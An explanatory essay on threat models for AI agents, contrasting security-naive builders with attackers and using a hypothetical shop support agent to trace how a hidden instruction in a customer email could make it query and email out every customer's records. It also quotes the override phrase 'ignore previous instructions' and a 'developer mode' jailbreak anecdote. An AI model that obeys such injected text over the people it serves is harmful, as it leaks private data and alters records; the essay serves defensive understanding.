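# Assumptions about developers and attackers in threat models for AI agents

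## What does a threat model assume about the builder and the attacker?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a shell, a web browser, an email account or a database. Judging whether an agent is secure requires a threat model, which is a statement of what needs protection, from whom, what the attacker can do, and which parts of the system are trusted. Engineers have long written threat models for operating systems, bank networks and browsers, and researchers now write them for agents. These researchers usually describe the attacker with some care and say much less about the people who built the system.

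A threat model's results depend on what it assumes about the builder and the attacker. The builder, or developer, is whoever assembles the model, the software around it, the tools and the credentials into a working agent. A security-naive builder means well and tests that the product works, but does not consider how someone might abuse it. The matching attacker looks for what the builder missed.

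### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, passes text to the model, scans the output for requests to use a tool (tool calls), runs them, and feeds the results back as more text. The harness also holds the agent's permissions and the rules on which actions need a person's approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and elsewhere, calls roughly the same layer "scaffolding". *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent more narrowly, requiring that it also keep state over several turns and carry out plans.

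The model receives the builder's instructions, the user's request and every document the agent reads as one stream of tokens (word fragments). This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model treats text written by an attacker as an instruction. The injection is direct if the attacker types the text to the agent, and indirect if the text arrives in a web page, an email or a tool's output. An attacker using indirect injection needs neither an account on the system nor access to the model's internals.

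Two more terms come from operating system security. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the security claims to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats an ordinary program. When the model proposes an action, such as reading a file, a component called the reference monitor checks the proposal against a written policy and permits or refuses it. The monitor, the policy, the host operating system and the sandbox (the mechanism that isolates the agent) belong to the trusted computing base; most tools do not. A forbidden action that the monitor stops in time does not count as a violation, whatever led the model to propose it.

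### A support agent

Suppose a small online shop uses an agent to answer customer email. The agent has one tool to read the support inbox, another to query the order database, and a third to send email. The database tool logs in with an administrator's credential, so it can read and change every table. The email tool can send to any address, and nobody reviews messages before they go out. The shop's developer tested the agent on a few dozen questions about late parcels and refunds, and it answered them well.

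The agent's trust boundaries lie where a stranger's email enters the model's input and where the model's requests reach the database and the mail server. The developer did not think of these points as boundaries and did not apply least privilege, the principle of giving each component only the permissions its task needs.

### What goes into the model

For this agent, the assets are the order records, the personal details in them, and the shop's reputation as an email sender. Chu describes the attacker by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. The attacker may be outside the system and able only to plant content, inside it as a user with limited rights, or upstream among the suppliers of models and tools. Their knowledge can range from seeing only inputs and outputs, through familiarity with the architecture, to full access. Their goal may be to extract private data, alter the agent's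 behaviour or stop it working. Persistence is whether they attack in a single interaction or over many sessions. A stranger who writes to the shop's support address is outside the system, but their position doesn't establish their knowledge, goal or persistence.

The remaining entries, the trusted components and the exclusions, are also assumptions about the builder, though papers rarely label them that way. Placing the harness inside the trusted computing base amounts to assuming that whoever wrote it made no mistake that matters. If an attack is excluded, its success does not count against the system.

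The policy raises the same problem less visibly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lets an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer set the policy, and concedes that enforcing it does not show that it captures what anyone intended. Suppose the shop's developer writes only two rules, which allow the agent to query the order database and to send email. A monitor could enforce them flawlessly and still do little to protect the customers' records, because hardly anything the agent did with those records would count as a violation.

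An old case in cryptography shows how much can depend on what a threat model excludes. In 1978 Needham and Schroeder published a protocol by which two parties, Alice and Bob, prove their identities to each other. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted so that only he can read them. Bob returns her number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice, and she sends his number back. In 1995 Lowe found an attack on this protocol. If Alice opens a session with a dishonest participant, Charlie, he can start a session with Bob in her name. Charlie cannot read Bob's reply, but he can forward it to Alice, who decrypts it and sends Bob's number to Charlie, as the protocol requires. Charlie can then use that number to convince Bob that he is Alice.

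In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham list the flaw behind Lowe's attack, which took seventeen years to find, among serious errors that went unnoticed for years. Their fix is to put the parties' names in the messages. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, points out that the original paper assumed a weaker attacker, who controls the network and can alter, copy or replay anything on it but is not one of the parties. The parties are people who "choose to communicate securely". Lowe's attack is impossible under those assumptions, so whether the protocol is secure against it depends on whether the attacker can be one of the parties.

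Anderson and Needham conclude that designers must state their starting assumptions and goals, as part of an "Explicitness Principle". The 1978 paper stated its assumptions, so readers can still determine what it claimed. If a threat model for an agent never mentions the builder's skill, readers can't determine what it claims.

### Four roles

The term "developer" is too broad for a threat model. Chu ranks the sources of instructions, from most to least trusted, as developer, operator, user and environment. The developer category covers both poisoning a model during training and designing the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions at the start of the model's input. In most agents, different people are responsible for training the model and designing the system prompt, so four roles are more useful.

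| Role | What it controls | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, including how well the model resists injected text | An outside AI company |
| Builder | Harness, tools, credentials, approval rules | The shop's developer |
| Deploying organisation | Whether the agent runs, on which data, with what logging | The shop |
| User | The tasks | The shop's support staff |

Customers hold none of these roles. Their email is content that the agent reads, so an instruction hidden in it would be an indirect injection.

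One person or company often fills several roles. A hobbyist who connects a model to a private mailbox is builder, deployer and user, and a company that trains a model and sells a coding agent built on it is both provider and builder. General-purpose agents further blur the line between builder and user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how the makers of Android offer a set of permissions, from which an app's developer picks for a program with a fixed job. A general-purpose agent gets its job from a sentence the user types, and the permissions it needs change with each task. A user who adds tools and accounts to such an agent is doing a builder's work, perhaps without noticing. The support agent is simpler because its job is fixed, so its builder could have listed in advance what it needs.

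Trusting a role can mean assuming that the people in it are honest or that they are competent. Chu warns that a defence is unsound if it assumes that every class of actor is honest. But the shop's developer is honest and still used an administrator's credential. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* comes closer to addressing competence with its "Human Weak Link" principle: a user may approve a prompt without understanding it, an administrator may set too permissive a policy, and a developer may put a bug in the reference monitor.

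### Accidents, attacks and secrets

A builder who tests carefully has usually prepared for accidents. Anderson and Needham contrast two imaginary machines: Murphy's computer, on which things go wrong by chance, and Satan's computer, which gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment because an opponent controls it. In his foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2001), Schneier explains that reliable software has to survive random errors, whereas secure software has to survive an intelligent adversary who repeatedly tries to make it fail.

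One of Anderson and Needham's cases shows why testing for chance faults does not cover deliberate attacks. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. The machines held the key and could check the PIN without calling the bank, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A man with a card encoder put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. He also taught others to do it. Tests with honest customers would have passed, since the right PIN produced cash and a wrong one did not. Chance damage to a strip would hardly ever have produced a working card for another person's account.

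That bank had overlooked something simple, which Anderson and Needham report was typical. In surveys of failures in banking systems and utility meters, the great majority came from attackers opportunistically exploiting blunders in design and management, and attackers seldom broke the encryption. The surveys date from the 1990s and concern other machines, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents fail this way. They do show that inattentive designers face opportunistic attackers in practice.

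A threat model also makes an assumption about what such an attacker knows, and cryptographers have long made a conservative one. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later put the principle as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) defines the modern version as a requirement that security rest on the choice of keys alone, and says designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. In a separate note, Petitcolas adds that designers don't have to publish a design, only to regard it as public while creating it.

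Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the threat model for the support agent assumes that the attacker knows which tools it has, what its system prompt contains and that its email tool accepts any recipient. Only the credentials count as secret. A naive builder is likely to assume that no stranger will ever learn how a small shop's agent works. The principle does not specify how much skill or effort to expect from the attacker. A demanding threat model assumes an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack until it works.

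### The naive builder as a choice

Research on browser extensions, the small programs that add features to a browser, used nearly the same pairing well before agents existed. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Saxena and Boodman, 2010) describes the developers of Firefox extensions as well-intentioned people, often not security experts, whose buggy code malicious websites can exploit. *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) makes this its explicit threat model. The developers mean well but lack security expertise, and the attackers are hostile websites and people who tamper with network traffic. Malicious extensions are out of scope because stopping them takes quite different methods, such as warnings to users and security scans of the extension market.

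Carlini and colleagues also tested the assumption. They reviewed 100 Chrome extensions and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. In 31 extensions, at least one flaw came from ignoring two precautions that need no expertise: loading data over an encrypted connection where one exists, and inserting untrusted text into a page as plain text so that it cannot run as code. Of the 50 most popular extensions, 22 were vulnerable, compared with 18 of 50 chosen at random, although popular extensions are more likely to have professional authors. Because the review examined code, it could not show whether an author didn't know about a precaution or knew and didn't bother. "Security-naive" is therefore best read as describing how someone built a system, and it may apply to a skilled engineer in a hurry.

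A threat model can also assume an expert builder who configures every trusted component correctly, and it does so in effect whenever it takes the harness and the policy as given. Or it can assume a builder who is competent but fallible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a case in which the developers of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, had plainly thought about attackers but overlooked one route. Claude Code required a person's approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but mistakenly let the network command "ping" run without it.

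The builder may also be the attacker. In *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) assumed that the user and the model provider were benign and studied two threats to a shopping chatbot. The insider was a malicious developer, or an intruder who had taken over the application, and could rewrite both the customer's questions and the model's answers. In the outsider threat, the developer was benign and the attacker could only poison the database the application used. On GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models of the time, human judges found toxic answers in 78 to 100 per cent of the outsider's trials and in all of the trials where the insider altered the system prompt.

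A threat model that leaves out the malicious builder can leave users unprotected from one, as the browser case also shows. *The Most Dangerous Code in the Browser* (Heule, Rifkin and colleagues, 2015) argued that Chrome's "benign-but-buggy" assumption about extensions had produced mechanisms to protect extensions from websites but none to protect a user's data from an extension. More than 71 per cent of the 500 most popular extensions asked for permission to read and change the user's data on every website. The paper also cited research that had found at least one malicious extension in the browsers of roughly 5 per cent of people visiting Google.

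## Why does an agent built with no attacker in mind fail so easily?

The online shop's support agent reads customers' email, queries the order database with an administrator's credential, and sends replies that nobody reviews. Suppose a stranger emails the support address with a question about a late parcel. Further down the email, the stranger asks any AI system handling the message to send the names, addresses and recent orders of all the shop's customers to a mailbox given there.

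### The path of one email

The harness fetches the email and adds it to the model's input, in the same token stream as the system prompt. The developer thought of the inbox as a source of questions, and so assumed that nothing in an email could work as an instruction.

The model then continues from everything in that stream. If it treats the stranger's paragraph as an instruction, it proposes a query for every customer's records, whereas an honest email would have led to a query for one order. The developer assumed that the model would follow only the system prompt and the shop's staff. Recent models ignore most injected text, but if the model follows it here, nothing else in this agent keeps the data from the stranger.

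The harness passes the query to the database with an administrator's credential, so the database returns every row. The developer chose that credential assuming that any query from the agent would serve the customer whose email it was answering. The database cannot check this, because the credential identifies the agent and not the person whose words led to the query.

Finally, the model puts the records into an email and the email tool sends it. The developer assumed that outgoing messages would be harmless replies to customers. Restricting the tool to replies would not have prevented the theft, since the stranger could have asked the agent to include the list in its reply.

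UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides, describes a similar attack on an assistant that can run shell commands. An instruction to delete as many files as possible is hidden in a part of an email that mail programs don't display. The user has only asked for a summary of new mail, and each step is routine. The slides also note that recovery tools can restore files but cannot undo a disclosure. The shop could rebuild a damaged table from a backup, but its customers' addresses would remain exposed once leaked.

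The developer's tests could not have revealed any of this, because honest customers don't write such paragraphs. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an extreme example of a flaw that chance would hardly ever expose. A one-kilobyte input can take about 10^2400 values. Suppose that 10^100 of them make a program misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly not find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one.

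### The confused deputy

Programmers met this pattern long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it, because the compiler had permission to change that file even though the customer did not.

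Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The routine that wrote debugging output was correct when written, and became wrong when the engineers gave the compiler more permissions. Checking file names would not have fixed the problem. A rule protecting the billing file would have missed other sensitive files in the directory, and a rule protecting the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. A customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing file.

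The support agent is a deputy of this kind, since it holds the shop's authority over the database and acts on text from strangers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. A builder who adds tools one at a time and tests each can therefore create the vulnerability without making a mistake in any of them.

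An agent is harder to fix than the compiler was. Tymshare's engineers first added a command that let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using. A harness could offer a model the same choice, but the model would choose after reading the stranger's email, which could influence the choice. For this reason David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). David C advises builders to work out the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools. By that standard, the shop has in effect given an administrator's login to anyone who can email it.

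### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers builders a shorter test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The support agent has all three. It is exposed to untrusted content because anyone can write to its inbox. Email is an obvious way to send data out, but builders can easily overlook others. A tool that fetches a web page or loads an image can send data in the address it requests, and so can a link that the user clicks.

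Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. When researchers found such flaws in commercial products, Willison reports, the vendors usually blocked the channel for sending data out. According to UT Austin's slides, an agent's task often makes one of the three unavoidable. An agent that reviews code from strangers has to read untrusted content, for example, so its builder must remove one of the other two. The shop's support agent has to both read strangers' email and answer it, so its developer can only restrict the private data.

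Willison's test covers theft but not damage. The administrator's credential also lets the support agent change records, so a hostile email could redirect parcels or delete orders even if the agent couldn't send anything out. The slides describe an attack more broadly, as connecting an untrusted source to a dangerous "sink", meaning any tool that can change or disclose something.

### Why SQL injection has a fix

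Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack that has been around for nearly thirty years. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types fragments of SQL can change what the query does. The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a query with blanks and supplies the visitor's text separately, as values for the blanks, so the database never interprets that text as an instruction.

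Processors can enforce a similar separation. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains, an operating system can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so the processor will not run data from an untrusted source as code. Attackers have found ways around this by reusing code already in memory, but it remains a basic protection.

Language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and David C stresses that nothing in this process distinguishes instructions from data. Developers can train a model to give some text priority, or mark other text as data, but they are adding a distinction the technology doesn't inherently have. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection, and worries that engineers who think the two are alike will expect it to be. OpenAI made a similar admission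 in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, goes further and calls prevention impossible in the general case. A reader replied that the paper behind this claim doesn't prove it, and that a model that doesn't process a single undifferentiated stream of tokens might avoid the problem. David C's more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the argument depends on how current models work.

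A strict separation would also make agents less useful. People often want an agent to follow instructions it finds while working, such as those in the documentation for a service it has to use. Separation would not stop every attack either, since an attacker can supply false data without giving any instruction. For example, a stranger could tell the shop's agent that another customer's delivery address had changed.

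### The usual first repairs

A developer who learns about the hostile email will probably try a quick fix. The quickest is to add a warning to the system prompt never to act on instructions in customers' email. But the model receives the warning in the same token stream as the attack and may follow either one. UT Austin's slides include the objection that this kind of defence relies on the attacked component to protect itself.

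An agent with such a warning can still resist attacks very well. In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval challenged people to email his AI assistant and make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its prompt told it not to follow emailed instructions. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Willison (2026) took this as a sign that AI companies' training against injection is working, but still advised against any deployment in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 1 in 2,000, with 95 per cent confidence. They were probably neither, and a more skilled attacker might do better. It is also unclear how much of the result was due to the warning and how much to the training.

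The developer might instead put each email between markers, such as a pair of XML tags, and tell the model that everything between them is data. David C accepts that this makes injection harder. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only a learned tendency to treat the text between them differently. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past such markers, and that attacks can succeed even on models trained to respect them.

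A keyword filter is ordinary code outside the model, so an attacker's wording can't change how it works. It might reject any email containing the phrase "ignore previous instructions". But it catches only the phrases on its list, and attackers can rephrase endlessly. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that attackers can also change the language, script or formatting while keeping the meaning. The email to the shop would hardly need such tricks, because a request for a list of recent orders uses the same words as genuine support mail. Some vendors claim that their more elaborate products detect 95 per cent of attacks, a rate Willison calls a failing grade in web security.

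An approval prompt requires a person to approve a tool call before it runs. In the shop, a member of staff would see each email's recipient and text and decide whether to send it. Anyone who read a reply full of other people's addresses would stop it. But someone who approves two hundred ordinary replies a day is likely to stop reading them, and UT Austin's slides warn that approval prompts fail when reviewers are fatigued. The slides recommend that people concentrate on actions that send something out or cannot be reversed, but this doesn't help the shop much because every reply sends something out. An approval prompt on email also wouldn't stop a query that alters the order table.

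### How small chances add up

These repairs lower the chance that a given email will succeed, but an attacker may need only one success. If each of n emails independently succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a builder makes 20 security decisions, such as which permissions to give each tool, and has a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, so the builder will usually leave an attacker a way in.

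One person's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since someone who forgets about attackers in one place will probably forget about them elsewhere. Suppose an agent has 20 places where a mistake would leave a hole, and the average chance of a mistake at each is 5 per cent. If 5 per cent of builders make every mistake and the rest make none, only 5 per cent of agents have a hole. If mistakes never occur together, every agent has exactly one. For a case in between, suppose half of all builders are careful, with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each place, and half are naive, with a 9 per cent chance. About 18 per cent of the careful builders' agents then have at least one hole, compared with 85 per cent of the naive builders' agents and 52 per cent of all agents. These rates are invented, but they show why a threat model that assumes a naive builder shouldn't use the average for all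 builders.

The same formula applies to repeated attacks. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time succeeds at least once in 100 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If 1 per cent of agents always fell for the attack and the others never did, the probability would stay at 1 per cent however many times the attacker tried. If the attacker learned from each failure, the probability could rise above 63 per cent.

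Published tests show the effect of repeated tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan for one model, and Schneier quotes figures from July 2026 for three others. The last column applies the formula to the single-try success rate.

| Model | One try | Number of tries | Measured success | Success if tries were independent |
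|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Repetition helped the attackers in every case, but less than it would have if the tries had been independent. One reason is that a test usually combines easy and hard targets. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an experiment with five malicious tasks and a model from October 2024. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent on one try to 80 per cent after 25. If each try had independently had a 57 per cent chance, success after 25 would have been almost certain. The same averages would arise if four of the tasks worked 71 per cent of the time and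 the fifth never worked. An attacker who can choose the task therefore gains more from repetition than the average increase.

Attack success rates also depend on the setting the model runs in, so a builder can't assume that a rate measured in one setting will hold in another. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt.

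Using several defences at once helps less if they tend to fail together. If four defences each stopped 90 per cent of attacks and failed independently, only 1 attack in 10,000 would get through. But a warning and a set of markers both rely on how the model reads its input, so text that defeats one may well defeat the other. Yudkowsky gives the example of a programmer who encrypts a file and hides seven keys in seven places on the same computer. Someone who has found a way to read the first two keys can probably read the rest.

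### Patching attacks and removing assumptions

In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) blames insecure voting machines, medical devices and payment systems on designers who are too busy making things work to notice how someone could make them fail. He once opened a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants by post. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, while Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to any name and address he wrote on the card. Some readers objected that good engineers routinely study failure. Another replied that engineers mostly study accidents, such as floods and lightning, rather than attacks.

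Yudkowsky's dialogue divides this mindset into two skills. The first, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The second, which is rarer, is finding the assumptions a system's security depends on and redesigning the system so that it no longer needs them. People who lack both skills, such as the shop's developer, picture how a system will work and don't ask how it might fail. Yudkowsky calls them "happy innocents".

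His main example is a file of users' passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia hides the file, or encrypts it and hides the key. The computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do so. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a value that is easy to calculate from the password but infeasible to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the results. Someone who steals the file can still guess weak passwords, but the system's security no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

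In another of Yudkowsky's examples, companies sent automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies, along with undeliverable messages that included bank account statements. A programmer with ordinary paranoia would ask how likely anyone was to register the domain, but Yudkowsky would rather design the messages so that it doesn't matter whether anyone does.

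The warning, the markers and the keyword filter all leave the shop relying on the model not to follow a stranger's instructions. The developer could remove that assumption by limiting the database tool to the orders of the customer whose email the agent is answering. Even a stranger with complete control of the model would then get only what that customer could get by asking. David C cites a similar general rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. The narrower tool adds an assumption, that the shop knows which customer sent an email. People can forge sender addresses, but the shop can check identity by ordinary means, such as a login.

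Neither Schneier nor Yudkowsky offers data, and Yudkowsky's argument is a fictional dialogue in which the expert wins every point. When the other character suggests that the two skills differ only in degree, the expert grants that the boundary may be fuzzy. That doesn't affect the argument about design, because a computer with a hidden key can still reveal the passwords and hashing prevents this, no matter who thinks of either method.

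Yudkowsky's further claim, that people without the mindset always fail to secure a system of any complexity, is harder to defend. Much software is adequately secure because ordinary programmers followed routine practice. In David C's history of SQL injection, for example, the attacks peaked around 2010, a decade of breaches led to better defaults, and websites now rarely have the flaw. Most web developers probably did not learn to think like attackers in that time. Somebody had to invent the parameterised query, which supports the case for removing assumptions, but other developers could use it without being able to invent it.

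*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to the dialogue, concedes part of this. The builder of a very simple internet-connected system can look up the usual precautions, use components that professionals have checked, and do fairly well. If software holds no money or valuable data and can't hurt anyone, fixing bugs as they appear may be the best use of limited resources. This doesn't apply to a new and complicated kind of system, for which nobody has worked out the usual precautions. A builder also needs some security awareness to recognise which software can do serious harm.

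A reader with experience of fraud prevention took the objection further in a comment on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. The reader argued that large companies accept some fraud each year as a tiny part of their costs and skip the elaborate precautions their security experts would like, yet the financial system still works. This policy is reasonable when a company can measure its losses and they stay small, but the shop can't count on either condition. A single email could leak every customer's records, and the shop might never find out because nobody reviews outgoing mail.

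Routine practice would still have removed some of the support agent's weaknesses. Least privilege, for example, would have ruled out the administrator's credential. No routine fix works as well against the model's tendency to follow injected text, although builders benefit when a model provider trains its model to resist. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's own tests, attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were independent and typical, the true success rate could be as high as about 2 per cent. The choice of model makes a large difference. In figures Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 43.9 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A developer who has never heard of prompt injection has no reason to compare models' resistance to it.

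## How much do the builders of agents know about security?

Builders may leave out a precaution, such as limiting a support agent's credential, because they don't know about it, have no incentive to spend time on it, or know about it but don't think to apply it. Carlini and colleagues read the code of browser extensions but could not tell which of these causes was responsible. Interviews and experiments can reveal more, because builders should respond differently depending on the cause. For example, a reminder should help a builder who already knows about the precaution but do little for one who doesn't.

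### Independent agent developers

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, interviewed 28 people in China who build AI agents independently, alone or in small teams. The researchers recruited mainly through the social platforms Rednote and WeChat. From 80 respondents, they invited the 28 who had built at least one agent independently of a company. Only one had a background in security or privacy. Thirteen built their agents themselves or called a model's programming interface directly, and eight used low-code platforms, which let people assemble an agent with little programming. In interviews averaging 40 minutes, the researchers asked how participants understood security and privacy risks, where they had learned about them, what they did about them, and what stopped them from doing more.

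Participants worried mostly about what their agents might say, such as wrong answers in educational tools, copyright problems, and responses to a child asking how to make a bomb. Only one raised prompt injection without being asked, comparing it to attacks on databases. Eight recognised that someone might attack an agent with crafted text, for instance to extract its instructions. One of them described a viewer who posted a comment beginning with "developer mode" and told an on-screen digital character to meow 100 times, which it did. Eleven did not know about attacks such as reverse engineering a model, even when the interviewer brought them up.

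The paper concludes that these developers are blind to vulnerabilities such as prompt injection, but its counts support a weaker claim. Developers who don't raise a risk unprompted may still recognise it, and another participant had learned to counter prompt injection in company training. Developers who rent a model from a large provider also have little need to know about reverse engineering. And if an agent for children has no tools and holds no private data, harmful output may well be its biggest risk. But its builder might not update the list of risks after connecting the agent to a mailbox.

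The developers mostly improvised their safeguards. Thirteen had made their own, such as custom encryption code or modules for removing names from data, and few used specialised security tools. Ten had restricted their agents to fixed workflows to limit errors by the model. A fixed workflow also limits what an injected instruction can make an agent do, so some of these developers had probably reduced a risk they weren't thinking about. But six said they had left out controls on their servers because they assumed reputable services were secure by default.

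Lack of knowledge was only part of the explanation. Nine participants were postponing security and privacy work until their product grew or faced a concrete threat, and nine cited a lack of time, money or computing power. Ten placed some of the responsibility on others, such as the platforms they used. Developers also thought that a product with few users largely didn't need precautions, which assumes that attackers choose their targets by size. Eleven said that their products received little or no legal or regulatory auditing, largely because the developers distributed them through channels such as chat groups instead of app stores.

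The sample is small, and people who volunteer for such an interview may be more engaged than most. The researchers also relied on participants' accounts of their own work, so the study cannot show how many of their agents an attacker could have broken.

### When nobody asks for security

Experiments on password storage avoid that problem, because researchers can inspect the code developers write. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017) asked 20 computer science students to store users' passwords for a website. Half were told only that the study was about how easy a programming interface was to use. The other half were explicitly told to store the passwords securely.

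*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, by the same group, extended the experiment. When the task included a sentence telling students to make their solution secure, 14 of 20 attempted to, compared with 2 of 20 when it did not. The students were not taught how to do this, so most of the 14 must already have known that passwords need protection and roughly how to provide it. But the other six did not attempt a secure solution, despite being told to.

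*If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019) reports a field study with freelance developers, run to test whether students had treated the task as an exercise and would take more care in a real job. The freelancers did not do much better. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) reports that developers seldom stored passwords securely without prompting, even when they believed they were working for a company, and that the freelancers held a wider range of misconceptions than the students. Zhang and colleagues cite a later comparison in which company developers did better than freelancers, so the student results probably overstate the problem in established firms.

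*Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* also examined why developers stored passwords as they did. Developers whose methods were insecure thought they were following best practice. Telling such developers to write secure code cannot help much, because they believe they already do.

Password storage is an easier test for developers than prompt injection. Everyone knows that passwords are sensitive, and hashing has been the standard remedy for decades. Prompt injection is newer, and a support inbox doesn't look like something that needs protection. A shop owner who commissions an agent is also less likely to ask for resistance to prompt injection than for secure passwords. We can't infer a failure rate for agent builders from the experiments, but the results give no reason to expect that builders will think of attackers without being asked to.

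### Experienced developers and their tools

Companies employ more experienced people, and some train them in security. In *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*, Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues (2025) tested whether common beliefs about company developers are true. They first asked security researchers what they usually assume about practice. The most common assumption among the 22 who replied was that ordinary developers lack the knowledge to build security features securely. Hermann and colleagues then interviewed 26 professionals from 15 companies, who had been in their roles for an average of 8.4 years. The group included developers, architects, project managers and security engineers.

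They judged the assumption "partially accurate". Twenty-three interviewees said that ordinary developers build security features, such as logins and access controls, as part of their normal work. Eighteen said that non-experts, including customers, lacked basic security knowledge. One architect explained that developers are often unsure how someone could bypass a feature because they don't know what attackers do. Even so, most had a practical idea of how to build the features, and 17 reported some form of threat modelling, usually an informal discussion of what could go wrong.

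Twenty-five interviewees said their teams tested security features, but mostly with the methods they used for any other feature. A few described checking that the system refused unauthorised access. The interviewees rarely mentioned tests in which someone deliberately abuses the system, the same gap as in the shop's testing.

Incentives explain part of this. Twenty-two interviewees considered security important, but less so than functionality. One developer ranked the priorities as "functionality, performance, security". Nineteen said that projects usually began without security requirements because customers could not say what they needed. Only people in regulated fields, such as banking and car manufacturing, reported starting with clear requirements. Developers there gave security features higher priority because their products had to comply with the law. Individual skill probably doesn't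 explain the difference, since participants who had worked in several fields gave the same explanation.

Another possible explanation is that the tools cause many of the errors. Some researchers told Hermann and colleagues that security libraries are so complicated that developers misuse them. The interviewees mostly disagreed and found libraries well documented and easy to add to a program. By the study's count, 19 of the 26 contradicted the claim, one supported it, and the rest were in between.

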